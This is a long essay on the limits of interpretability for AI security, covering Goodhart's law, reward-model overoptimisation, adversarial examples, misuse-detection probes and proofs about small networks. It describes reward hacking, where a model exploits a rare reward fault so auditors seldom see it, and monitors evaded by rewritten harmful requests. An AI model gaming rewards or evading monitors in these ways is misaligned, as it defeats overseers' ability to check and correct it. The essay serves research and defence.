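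Under strong selection, the largest errors in the unexplained part of a model matter most. Most measures of progress in interpretability are averages, such as the 60 to 80% of the variation in activations that natural language autoencoders capture, or the share of neurons with one main meaning. These averages describe typical errors, which matter most under weak selection, but they can't rule out large ones. A model that people understand 95% of, with only small surprises in the rest, could be safer than one they understand 99.9% of, if the last 0.1% contains a very large surprise.

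Heavy tails also weaken a common precaution. During training, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its behaviour barely changes. For instance, a model could exploit a fault in the reward in one answer in a million and gain ten million points each time. This would raise its average reward by ten points, but an auditor who read a thousand answers would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing the exploit.

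It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and their scores looked mostly thin-tailed. When they searched directly for text with extreme scores, they found only small gains. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and they expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

Thin tails are not enough either, because the reassuring results also assume that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. They describe a case in which errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only the scores of mediocre answers contain errors. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, and beyond a certain point harder selection stops helping.

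When errors are independent, selection at worst achieves nothing. In other settings it can do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which of these happens depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

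### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and understanding helps with some of them more than others.

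Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the formula for normal errors, where selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A more accurate measure reduces the effect, but only a perfect one would remove it.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so it is least reliable in the worst storms. Knowledge from ordinary conditions helps little unless it also covers extreme ones. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as especially hard to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

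Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records, without teaching them anything. Mechanistic interpretability is most promising for this form of Goodhart because it looks for causes and not just correlations.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The agent doesn't have to tamper with the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who picks the option that scores highest on a measure equal to the regulator's goal plus some noise. Across the full set of options, the noise is unrelated to the agent's goal. But the agent moves first and narrows the options, keeping those where large noise coincides with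 something the agent wants. When the regulator chooses from what is left, the noise that produces a high score also favours the agent.

A less noisy measure would leave the agent less to exploit. But the agent chooses what to do after seeing the measure, so an error that was harmless when nobody was looking for it may become harmful once the measure is in use.

### How reward models break under pressure

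In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but collecting enough human choices to measure the true quality throughout would have been too expensive. The team therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the team used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

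The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model wrote n answers and the proxy picked its favourite. In reinforcement learning, repeated training steps made answers with high proxy scores more likely. They measured how far each method had moved the model's behaviour by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward followed these formulas:

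Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α describes how much the model gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than the model's original ones. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

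Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped. They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional Goodhart. They think extremal Goodhart causes most of the later decline, because the optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. If independent, normally distributed errors were the only problem, the gold reward would never have fallen.

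They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might stop holding once models could. Their synthetic ground truth also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and what those people really want.

Later work has mostly supported the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model. One remedy for over-optimisation is to collect fresh human judgements and retrain the reward model during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final reward, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. The survey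 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

A study from September 2026 asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

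√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the limit very slowly. By the formula alone, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the achievable gain.

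They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted about as well in several tests. They have not yet tested it with human judges or by training the language model.

A defender of interpretability can object that comparisons are a poor substitute for understanding. In the simplified model, the true values of different answers are independent, so learning one doesn't help us predict the others. Real understanding generalises, and finding a single cause may let us fix thousands of errors at once. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but in the experiments the proxies had to generalise to new prompts, and the gain still grew slowly.

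### When worst-case thinking is too strict

A literal worst-case test covers every input anyone could construct. No complicated system could pass it, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a flimsy safeguard and a good one. FAR.AI describes an attack more realistically, as a race in which the attacker may give up or attract the attention of security staff before finding a model that breaks.

The possibility of getting caught changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a 1% chance of getting the searcher shut out for good. Then the chance of success before that happens is:

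0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1%

The searcher's chance of success stays at 1% even if they could make a billion tries. If better understanding cuts the failure rate tenfold, that chance falls to about 0.1%, so the improvement again helps nearly as much against a searcher as it does for an ordinary user. A searcher who can return under 100 different names has a 63% chance of success, but the improvement still lowers it to about 10%. Understanding and monitoring therefore work much better together than the search arithmetic alone suggests.

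Combining safeguards also helps. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 tries, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. An attacker searching blindly with 100,000 tries then has a 0.1% chance of getting past both. This calculation holds only if the safeguards are independent, and one weakness common to both can undo most of the benefit. FAR.AI reports that the models that withstood its attacks had several independent layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar defence in depth. The company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so at that stage it relies heavily on restricting what models can access.

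The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a graded alternative to worst-case standards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the group's draft rates jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they apply, and how easy they are to find and use. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no more than other tools already offer gets the lowest rating for capability, even if it works every time. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the group advises against relying on it before then.

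The objection to worst-case thinking holds when the number of tries multiplied by the chance of failure per try stays well below one, and when people can notice a failure and recover from it. Both conditions are often met when attackers must go through a company's monitored service. They can also be met during development, if developers limit how many versions they test and keep one good test unused until the end.

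Blocking attackers after failed attempts does not work against someone who has downloaded a model's weights and can experiment unobserved. It also does not work against training, which continues after each failed attempt and uses every score to adjust the model. If a capable model has harmful aims of its own, developers may be unable to recover from a single successful attempt. A 1% chance of success is tolerable if the result is an embarrassing transcript, but not if it is permanent loss of control over the model.

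Searchers who are weak now may become stronger. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July, had failed every time. If a safeguard is adequate only because searching for a way past it is expensive, its developers have to recalculate that cost with each new generation of models.

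## Can a well-understood system still be insecure?

Defenders of interpretability can attribute these failures to ignorance, arguing that developers who could read a model from end to end would find its weaknesses first. Nobody can test this on a large model yet, because nobody can read one that completely. But people have long had to defend other systems whose workings they can read in full, and 2026 was a bad year for the security of those systems.

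### Software that anyone can read

Programmers write software in languages made for people to read, but still leave many security flaws in it. By mid-November, the organisations that register such flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck, which provided the count, believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has stayed stable. The increase is therefore probably due more to harder searching than to worse software.

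About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, whose source code has been public since the 1990s. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found one of the flaws, and the security company Wiz had independently found both, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Wiz's researchers say in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the flaws had been in PHP for decades.

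Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that people had noticed this kind of bug decades earlier but dismissed it as too hard to exploit. So experts knew about the weakness but underestimated how thoroughly anyone would ever be able to search. Wiz's researchers thought that turning the flaws into a working attack took such a complicated chain of steps that humans could barely manage it, and that AI had made it much easier.

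Reading code line by line doesn't prepare a reviewer for such chains. A program with 10,000 functions has about 50 million pairs of functions and 167 billion groups of three. A reviewer can understand every function perfectly and still have considered almost none of those combinations. The reviewer also tends to check that the code does what it should, whereas an attacker looks for anything else it can do.

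Understanding the code was very useful once somebody had found the flaws, because PHP's developers could identify the faulty code, correct it and send the fix to everyone. But they still didn't know how many other flaws remained. Less than a month later, another release fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities, and Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports PHP's warning that some were as dangerous as the October pair.

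### Ciphers with nothing hidden

PHP is a big program, and perhaps nobody has ever understood all of it. Flaws in an encryption algorithm can't be explained that way, because a complete and exact description of the algorithm can fit on a few pages. Cryptographers publish these descriptions and assume that an attacker knows everything except the key.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that tests of unreleased models had led each company independently to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses are not new, because they lie in the mathematics of the methods themselves. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

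The well-known RSA system illustrates how a cipher can be completely specified and still uncertain. (The companies did not say whether their findings have anything to do with it.) RSA relies on this problem: given a number n, find the two primes p and q for which

p × q = n

A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer, or proved that no such way exists. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. Its security depends on whether anyone could ever invent a practical way to undo the computation, and understanding what RSA computes isn't enough to rule that out.

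Cryptographers therefore rely on the record of failed attacks. According to the joint statement, systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". AI is now making many more of those attempts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing could hardly be better, since the world is just choosing new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that, in the best case, people will gain real confidence in the problems that survive.

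Knowledge of the mathematics is still important. It lets the two companies say that the newer standards, which rest on different principles, do not share these weaknesses. Without it, defenders would know something had broken but not what to replace it with.

### Does this carry over to neural networks?

One could object that nobody really understood PHP or the weakened ciphers, because anyone who did would have known about the flaws. Sharkey and colleagues' definition gives this objection some support, since it says that understanding can mean predicting a system's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. If that definition is applied strictly, a system can hardly be both well understood and insecure. But then reading all the parts of a system, however clearly they are labelled, is not enough to understand it. People also have to search for failures or prove that there are none, and programmers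 have produced such proofs for a few pieces of software. An interpretability researcher who labelled every neuron in a model would be in roughly the same position as PHP's reviewers in 2025.

Networks are harder to secure than PHP in several ways. People wrote PHP, and they designed ciphers to resist attack, whereas training sets a network's weights by reducing its average error. PHP's developers can also state exactly what must not happen, such as a stranger running code on the server, but no one has an equally exact rule for when an answer about chemistry becomes dangerous. A programmer can often correct a flaw by changing a few lines, while retraining a network to remove one bad behaviour may change others.

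Networks have some advantages too. A single flaw in PHP can give an attacker control of the whole server, but when a model fails, it often fails only partly, with a vague or useless answer. A company that runs its own model can also inspect every request.

PHP's flaws are separate mistakes, so fixing one leaves the others in place, but a network's failures might share a cause in the way it stores information. If researchers found and removed that cause, they could fix thousands of failures together, including undiscovered ones. Image classifiers are the best place to test this, because researchers have studied their failures for over ten years and have two good explanations for them.

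### Why tiny changes fool image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. Let f be the classifier, x a photograph and δ the alteration. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ at most ε

where ε is small enough that a person would still give the picture its original label. Nearly all neural networks are vulnerable to such examples. An example made for one network often fools another, which suggests that they are not random glitches.

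In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data and are not glitches. They altered photographs imperceptibly until a trained classifier misidentified them, then relabelled them to match its mistakes. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about what cats look like. On this account, a network learns many patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. It uses them because training rewards accuracy and doesn't require patterns to be visible to people or hard to alter.

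The rival account starts from superposition. When a network packs in more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is:

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i

Other features that overlap with the one for "cat" each add a small error to it, and the sum of these errors is called interference. Suppose 400 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, in one direction or the other, and each has a strength of 0.05. Each contributes only 0.0025. In an ordinary picture, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 0.05. This is why the network works well on average. But if someone chooses the signs so that all 400 agree, the contributions add up to 1, as much as if the picture contained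 a cat.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues found that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks superposition explained.

Later tests have strengthened the case in small networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) forced networks to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They used the resulting overlaps to predict which change to an input would do the most harm, and a standard search found almost the same change, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The arrangement of features also explained why adversarial examples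 for one network can work on another. Networks with nearly the same arrangement shared 98% of their adversarial examples, while networks with unrelated arrangements shared 5%.

The account fits real image classifiers less well. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of successful alterations with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet the classifiers still had adversarial examples. Something else must have caused many of those, perhaps superposition in earlier layers, which the researchers did not measure. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

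### An explanation without a remedy

Neither account has produced a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues came closest by making a set of training images with most of the fragile patterns removed. A classifier trained on these images in the normal way was moderately robust, but the researchers needed an already robust classifier to decide which patterns to remove.

The superposition account has a similar problem. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed that in toy networks, more superposition makes a network more vulnerable to attack, and training it to resist attack reduces superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness reduces superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions pack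 in fewer features. Nobody knows how to reduce superposition directly in a real network, so nobody can make one robust that way. Reducing superposition might also require a larger network or leave the network with fewer features, since superposition is how a network of limited size holds so many.

The method that does work is adversarial training, and it predates both of these accounts. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training pictures, developers minimise the average of the worst loss near each picture:

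minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ], with the size of δ at most ε

At every step of adversarial training, a search looks for the most damaging change and the network learns to resist it. Nobody has to know why the change works. The network becomes robust mainly against the kind and size of change the search tried.

Progress has still been slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, with each colour value altered by up to 8/255, or about 3%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on this test, about three points above the previous record, with a classifier that got roughly 94% of unaltered pictures right. They estimated that people would get about 90% of the altered ones right. The improvement came partly from using scaling laws for adversarial training, so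 the theory of deep learning made a classifier a little more secure by making the search-based method more efficient. From the same laws, they predicted that robustness would level off near 90% however much computing power they added.

Gorton and Lewis may well be right about the cause, but a correct explanation leads to a remedy only if it identifies something engineers can change with tradeoffs they are willing to accept.

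### Probes that guard real products

The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic and Google both use probes to stop people from misusing their models. Probes need very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every conversation while Claude is writing. If the score gets too high, a separate language model trained as a classifier also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to determine whether to stop the answer.

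The main difficulty was in training the probe. It has to judge a reply word by word, but each training example has one label for the whole conversation. A harmful reply can begin with several harmless sentences, and if the label applied equally to all of them, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings. The team first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. With hₜ for the activations at token t, the averaged score is:

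z̄ₜ = (1/16) Σ (w·hₜ₋ₖ + b), for k from 0 to 15

It then weights each position's training error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ). Positions that the probe scores as harmless add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe is barely penalized for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation, but it is penalized heavily for a high score in a harmless one.

Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

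| Version | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

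The safeguard once added noticeably to the cost of every answer but now adds almost nothing, and it refuses only one request in 2,000. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the version with the probe, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious breach but no universal jailbreak, which would get detailed answers to all eight questions.

It is less clear that the probe made the system harder to breach. The version with two classifiers and no probe should have 1.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts at its measured rate, and would have one or none by chance about half the time. Even at the old system's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues have better evidence from about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get past earlier safeguards. A probe and a classifier together stopped more of these attacks than two classifiers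 did, apparently because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. But nobody had designed the attacks with the probe in mind. The paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is not conclusive either, since they also found none in the two-classifier version and outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from the questions of honest security staff. Their chosen probe had an overall error of 2.6%, close to the 2.0% when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe's result was least certain gave a slightly lower error than using either alone, although the margins of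 uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into its products.

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This makes sense for a product, because nearly all requests are harmless, but two monitors with similar scores can still differ a lot under attack. Although the chosen probe scored nearly as well as Flash overall, it missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards, while Flash missed 21%. The miss rate on these requests is the measure closest to security. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

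The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic counted how often people found a method that worked on most of its test questions, while Google counted individual requests that went undetected. Anthropic's probe also checks both the request and the reply, and Google's checks only the request.

It is unclear how far this counts as understanding. Anthropic didn't have to find out where Claude represents dangerous chemistry. Its probe reads every layer because it performed worse when it read fewer. Google's team did learn that probes trained on short requests can fail on very long ones, and its redesigned probe largely solved that problem. But AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and test many candidate programs, found a probe design that did about as well as the team's.

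Still, these probes are enough to reject the claim that looking inside a model never makes it more secure. A company with a fixed budget can now afford to check every word of every conversation, and doing so blocks real attacks. The probes do not refute Pace's weaker claim that a tool can make a model more useful while some kinds of failure continue as before. Google's 42% is a fairly good example of this.

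### What attackers learn from the same research

Attackers can use interpretability research too. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call interpretability inherently dual-use because knowing how a safeguard works can help someone get around it, and a tool that corrects a model's factual errors can also introduce them. An attacker usually needs the model's weights to make full use of this knowledge, so the problem is bigger for open models than for those available only through a company's service.

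Barez and colleagues nevertheless oppose restricting the research. They argue that better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets independent researchers check claims, repeat experiments and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. But they say that someone who finds a weakness in a model in use should help its developer fix it before publishing, and that some analyses of safeguards may be too dangerous to publish at all. They also suggest that developers test their systems against attackers who have full knowledge of the safeguards. Cryptographers have long applied this standard to ciphers, and publishing the design of a safeguard that passes such a test does little to weaken it.

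Cryptographers are having the same argument. The US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is probably true when several groups have similar models, as Anthropic and OpenAI's separate discoveries suggest, but their reasoning is less persuasive for a discovery that would take everyone else years to make.

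The case for openness also depends on whether defenders can act before attackers do. Clubic reports that the median time between the publication of a software flaw and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. PHP's developers had fixes ready on the day they announced their two flaws, but more than a third of PHP websites were running versions too old to receive the official fixes. A company that runs its own model is in a better position because it can update a probe or classifier for all its users at once. Nobody can do that for downloaded copies of an open model, so a published weakness may remain exploitable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

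## What kind of understanding would support a guarantee?

If defenders could prove that no flaws were left, they would not have to race attackers to find each new one. Such a proof is a worst-case guarantee, which shows that a property holds for every input in a stated set, not only on average. For an AI model, people would most like a guarantee that nothing inside it will lead it to deceive its users. Interpretability researchers can currently offer only the much weaker assurance that they looked for a deceptive mechanism and did not find one.

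### Looking and not finding

How reassuring that report is depends on how good the search was. Suppose there was a chance p beforehand that the model contained a deceptive mechanism, and the search would have found it with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism is there anyway is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10%, a search that would find nine in ten such mechanisms lowers the chance to about 1%, while one that would find only half lowers it to about 5%. But nobody knows d for deception that arises by itself. Auditing games measure d only for planted flaws. When Karvonen and colleagues tried tools from those games on unplanted behaviour, the tools added nothing.

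One reason to expect a low d is that today's tools describe only part of what a network computes. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Describing every part would not be enough either, because parts with harmless labels can combine into a harmful plan, an objection Nanda raised to the neuron study.

They also describe a "proxy fidelity problem". Large networks are hard to read, so researchers often train a more readable proxy to imitate part of the original network, then look for circuits in the proxy. The proxy can produce nearly the same numbers by different steps, so it may lack a mechanism that is present in the original. Rare mechanisms are especially easy to lose, because omitting one that activates on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average error that the proxy is trained to reduce.

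Researchers can also be wrong about a tiny network that they study directly. Barez and colleagues point to networks trained on group operations, such as finding the single shuffle of a few cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda reported that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on the same kind of task and concluded that they instead sort the shuffles into families and work with those.

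In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and others found structure that both teams had missed, and tried to turn all three explanations into proofs of how accurate the networks were. The two earlier explanations gave no useful bound. With the new one, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles, in about a third of the time it takes to check every question. It fell short of that bound for the rest, even though the networks were tiny and nobody had hidden anything in them.

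### What a guarantee takes in software

Programmers have guarantees for a few programs. The best-known such program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program on a computer may read, write or run. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's code behaves as its specification requires, for any input from other programs.

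The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time to build the tools the team needed first. While working on the proof, the team found 144 defects in the code, after ordinary testing had found 16.

The team had to assume that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler. Other proofs showed that the kernel can keep one program from reading another's data, though not from inferring something about the data from how long operations take.

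AI models can now write much of such proofs. The task suits them because a proof checker rejects every wrong step, so nobody has to trust the model. It is unclear how much of those 20 years AI would save. But proving seL4 correct also depended on the team designing the kernel so that they could reason about it, and writing an exact specification of what it should do. Training does not arrange a network's weights to be easy to reason about, so anyone who wants a short proof about a network has to find structure in it first.

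### Proofs about a very small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether interpretability can supply that structure. They trained 151 small Transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all worked in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to into the output.

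We can prove how accurate such a network is without understanding how it works, by having a computer try all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. But if the list had ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many inputs.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated inputs made from the same numbers. The proof therefore only has to check the simple inputs. Lengthening the inputs from four numbers to ten would make the proof only about six times as long.

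The shortest proofs use nearly everything the researchers had learned about the network. For instance, they had found that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. They therefore don't have to check every combination of three numbers, and can assume the worst about whatever they leave unchecked.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
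|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use nearly all the known structure | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ by one technique. When the researchers know that a quantity barely varies, they split it into its average and a small remainder, and assume the worst only about the remainder. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found that, among short proofs, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation of a network, since a vague or mistaken explanation yields a long proof or a weak bound.

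The main obstacle to a guarantee is the small parts of a network that the explanation leaves out. Nobody knows how these parts interact, so a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product of these matrices introduced only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

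Depth makes this much worse. Suppose each layer of a network adds an unexplained error of at most ε, and can at worst double any error it receives. After L layers the error could be as large as:

(2ᴸ − 1)ε

If ε is one millionth, the bound is about 0.001 after ten layers, 1 after twenty and 1,000 after thirty. In a real network, most of these errors would probably cancel out, but a proof cannot use this unless somebody can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation a person could follow.

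Their guarantees are also about average accuracy. With a bound of 95.3%, the network could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs, and the bound doesn't show which of them would be most useful to an attacker. The later proofs for card shuffles also dealt with very small networks, and there seems to be no compact proof for a useful language model.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has given up on strict proof and aims for good estimates instead. It described its plan in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Developers would build a detector that flags a model's catastrophic outputs, then train the model to make them as rare as possible, which requires knowing how often they happen. Running the model on random inputs won't reveal an event that happens once in a billion billion tries.

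Knowledge of the structure might. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three separate conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million, and the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About three million samples are enough to estimate the three factors, whereas estimating the product directly would take about 10¹⁸.

In this example, if the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC argues that such a coincidence must have a structural reason, which a good explanation of the network would include. That is a conjecture about networks in general, so these estimates do not provide the kind of guarantee that seL4's proof does.

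ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to make accurate estimates. This is far from the engineer's hope of seeing how a model arrives at an answer, and closer to the other half of Sharkey and colleagues' definition, predicting what a network will do.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published the programme's clearest success so far. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, and left the weights random, as they are before training. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics of the activations, one layer at a time. The simplest are the averages.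 Next come covariances, which describe how two activations X and Y vary together:

κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

More expensive versions also track how groups of three or four activations vary together. The method never runs an input through the network.

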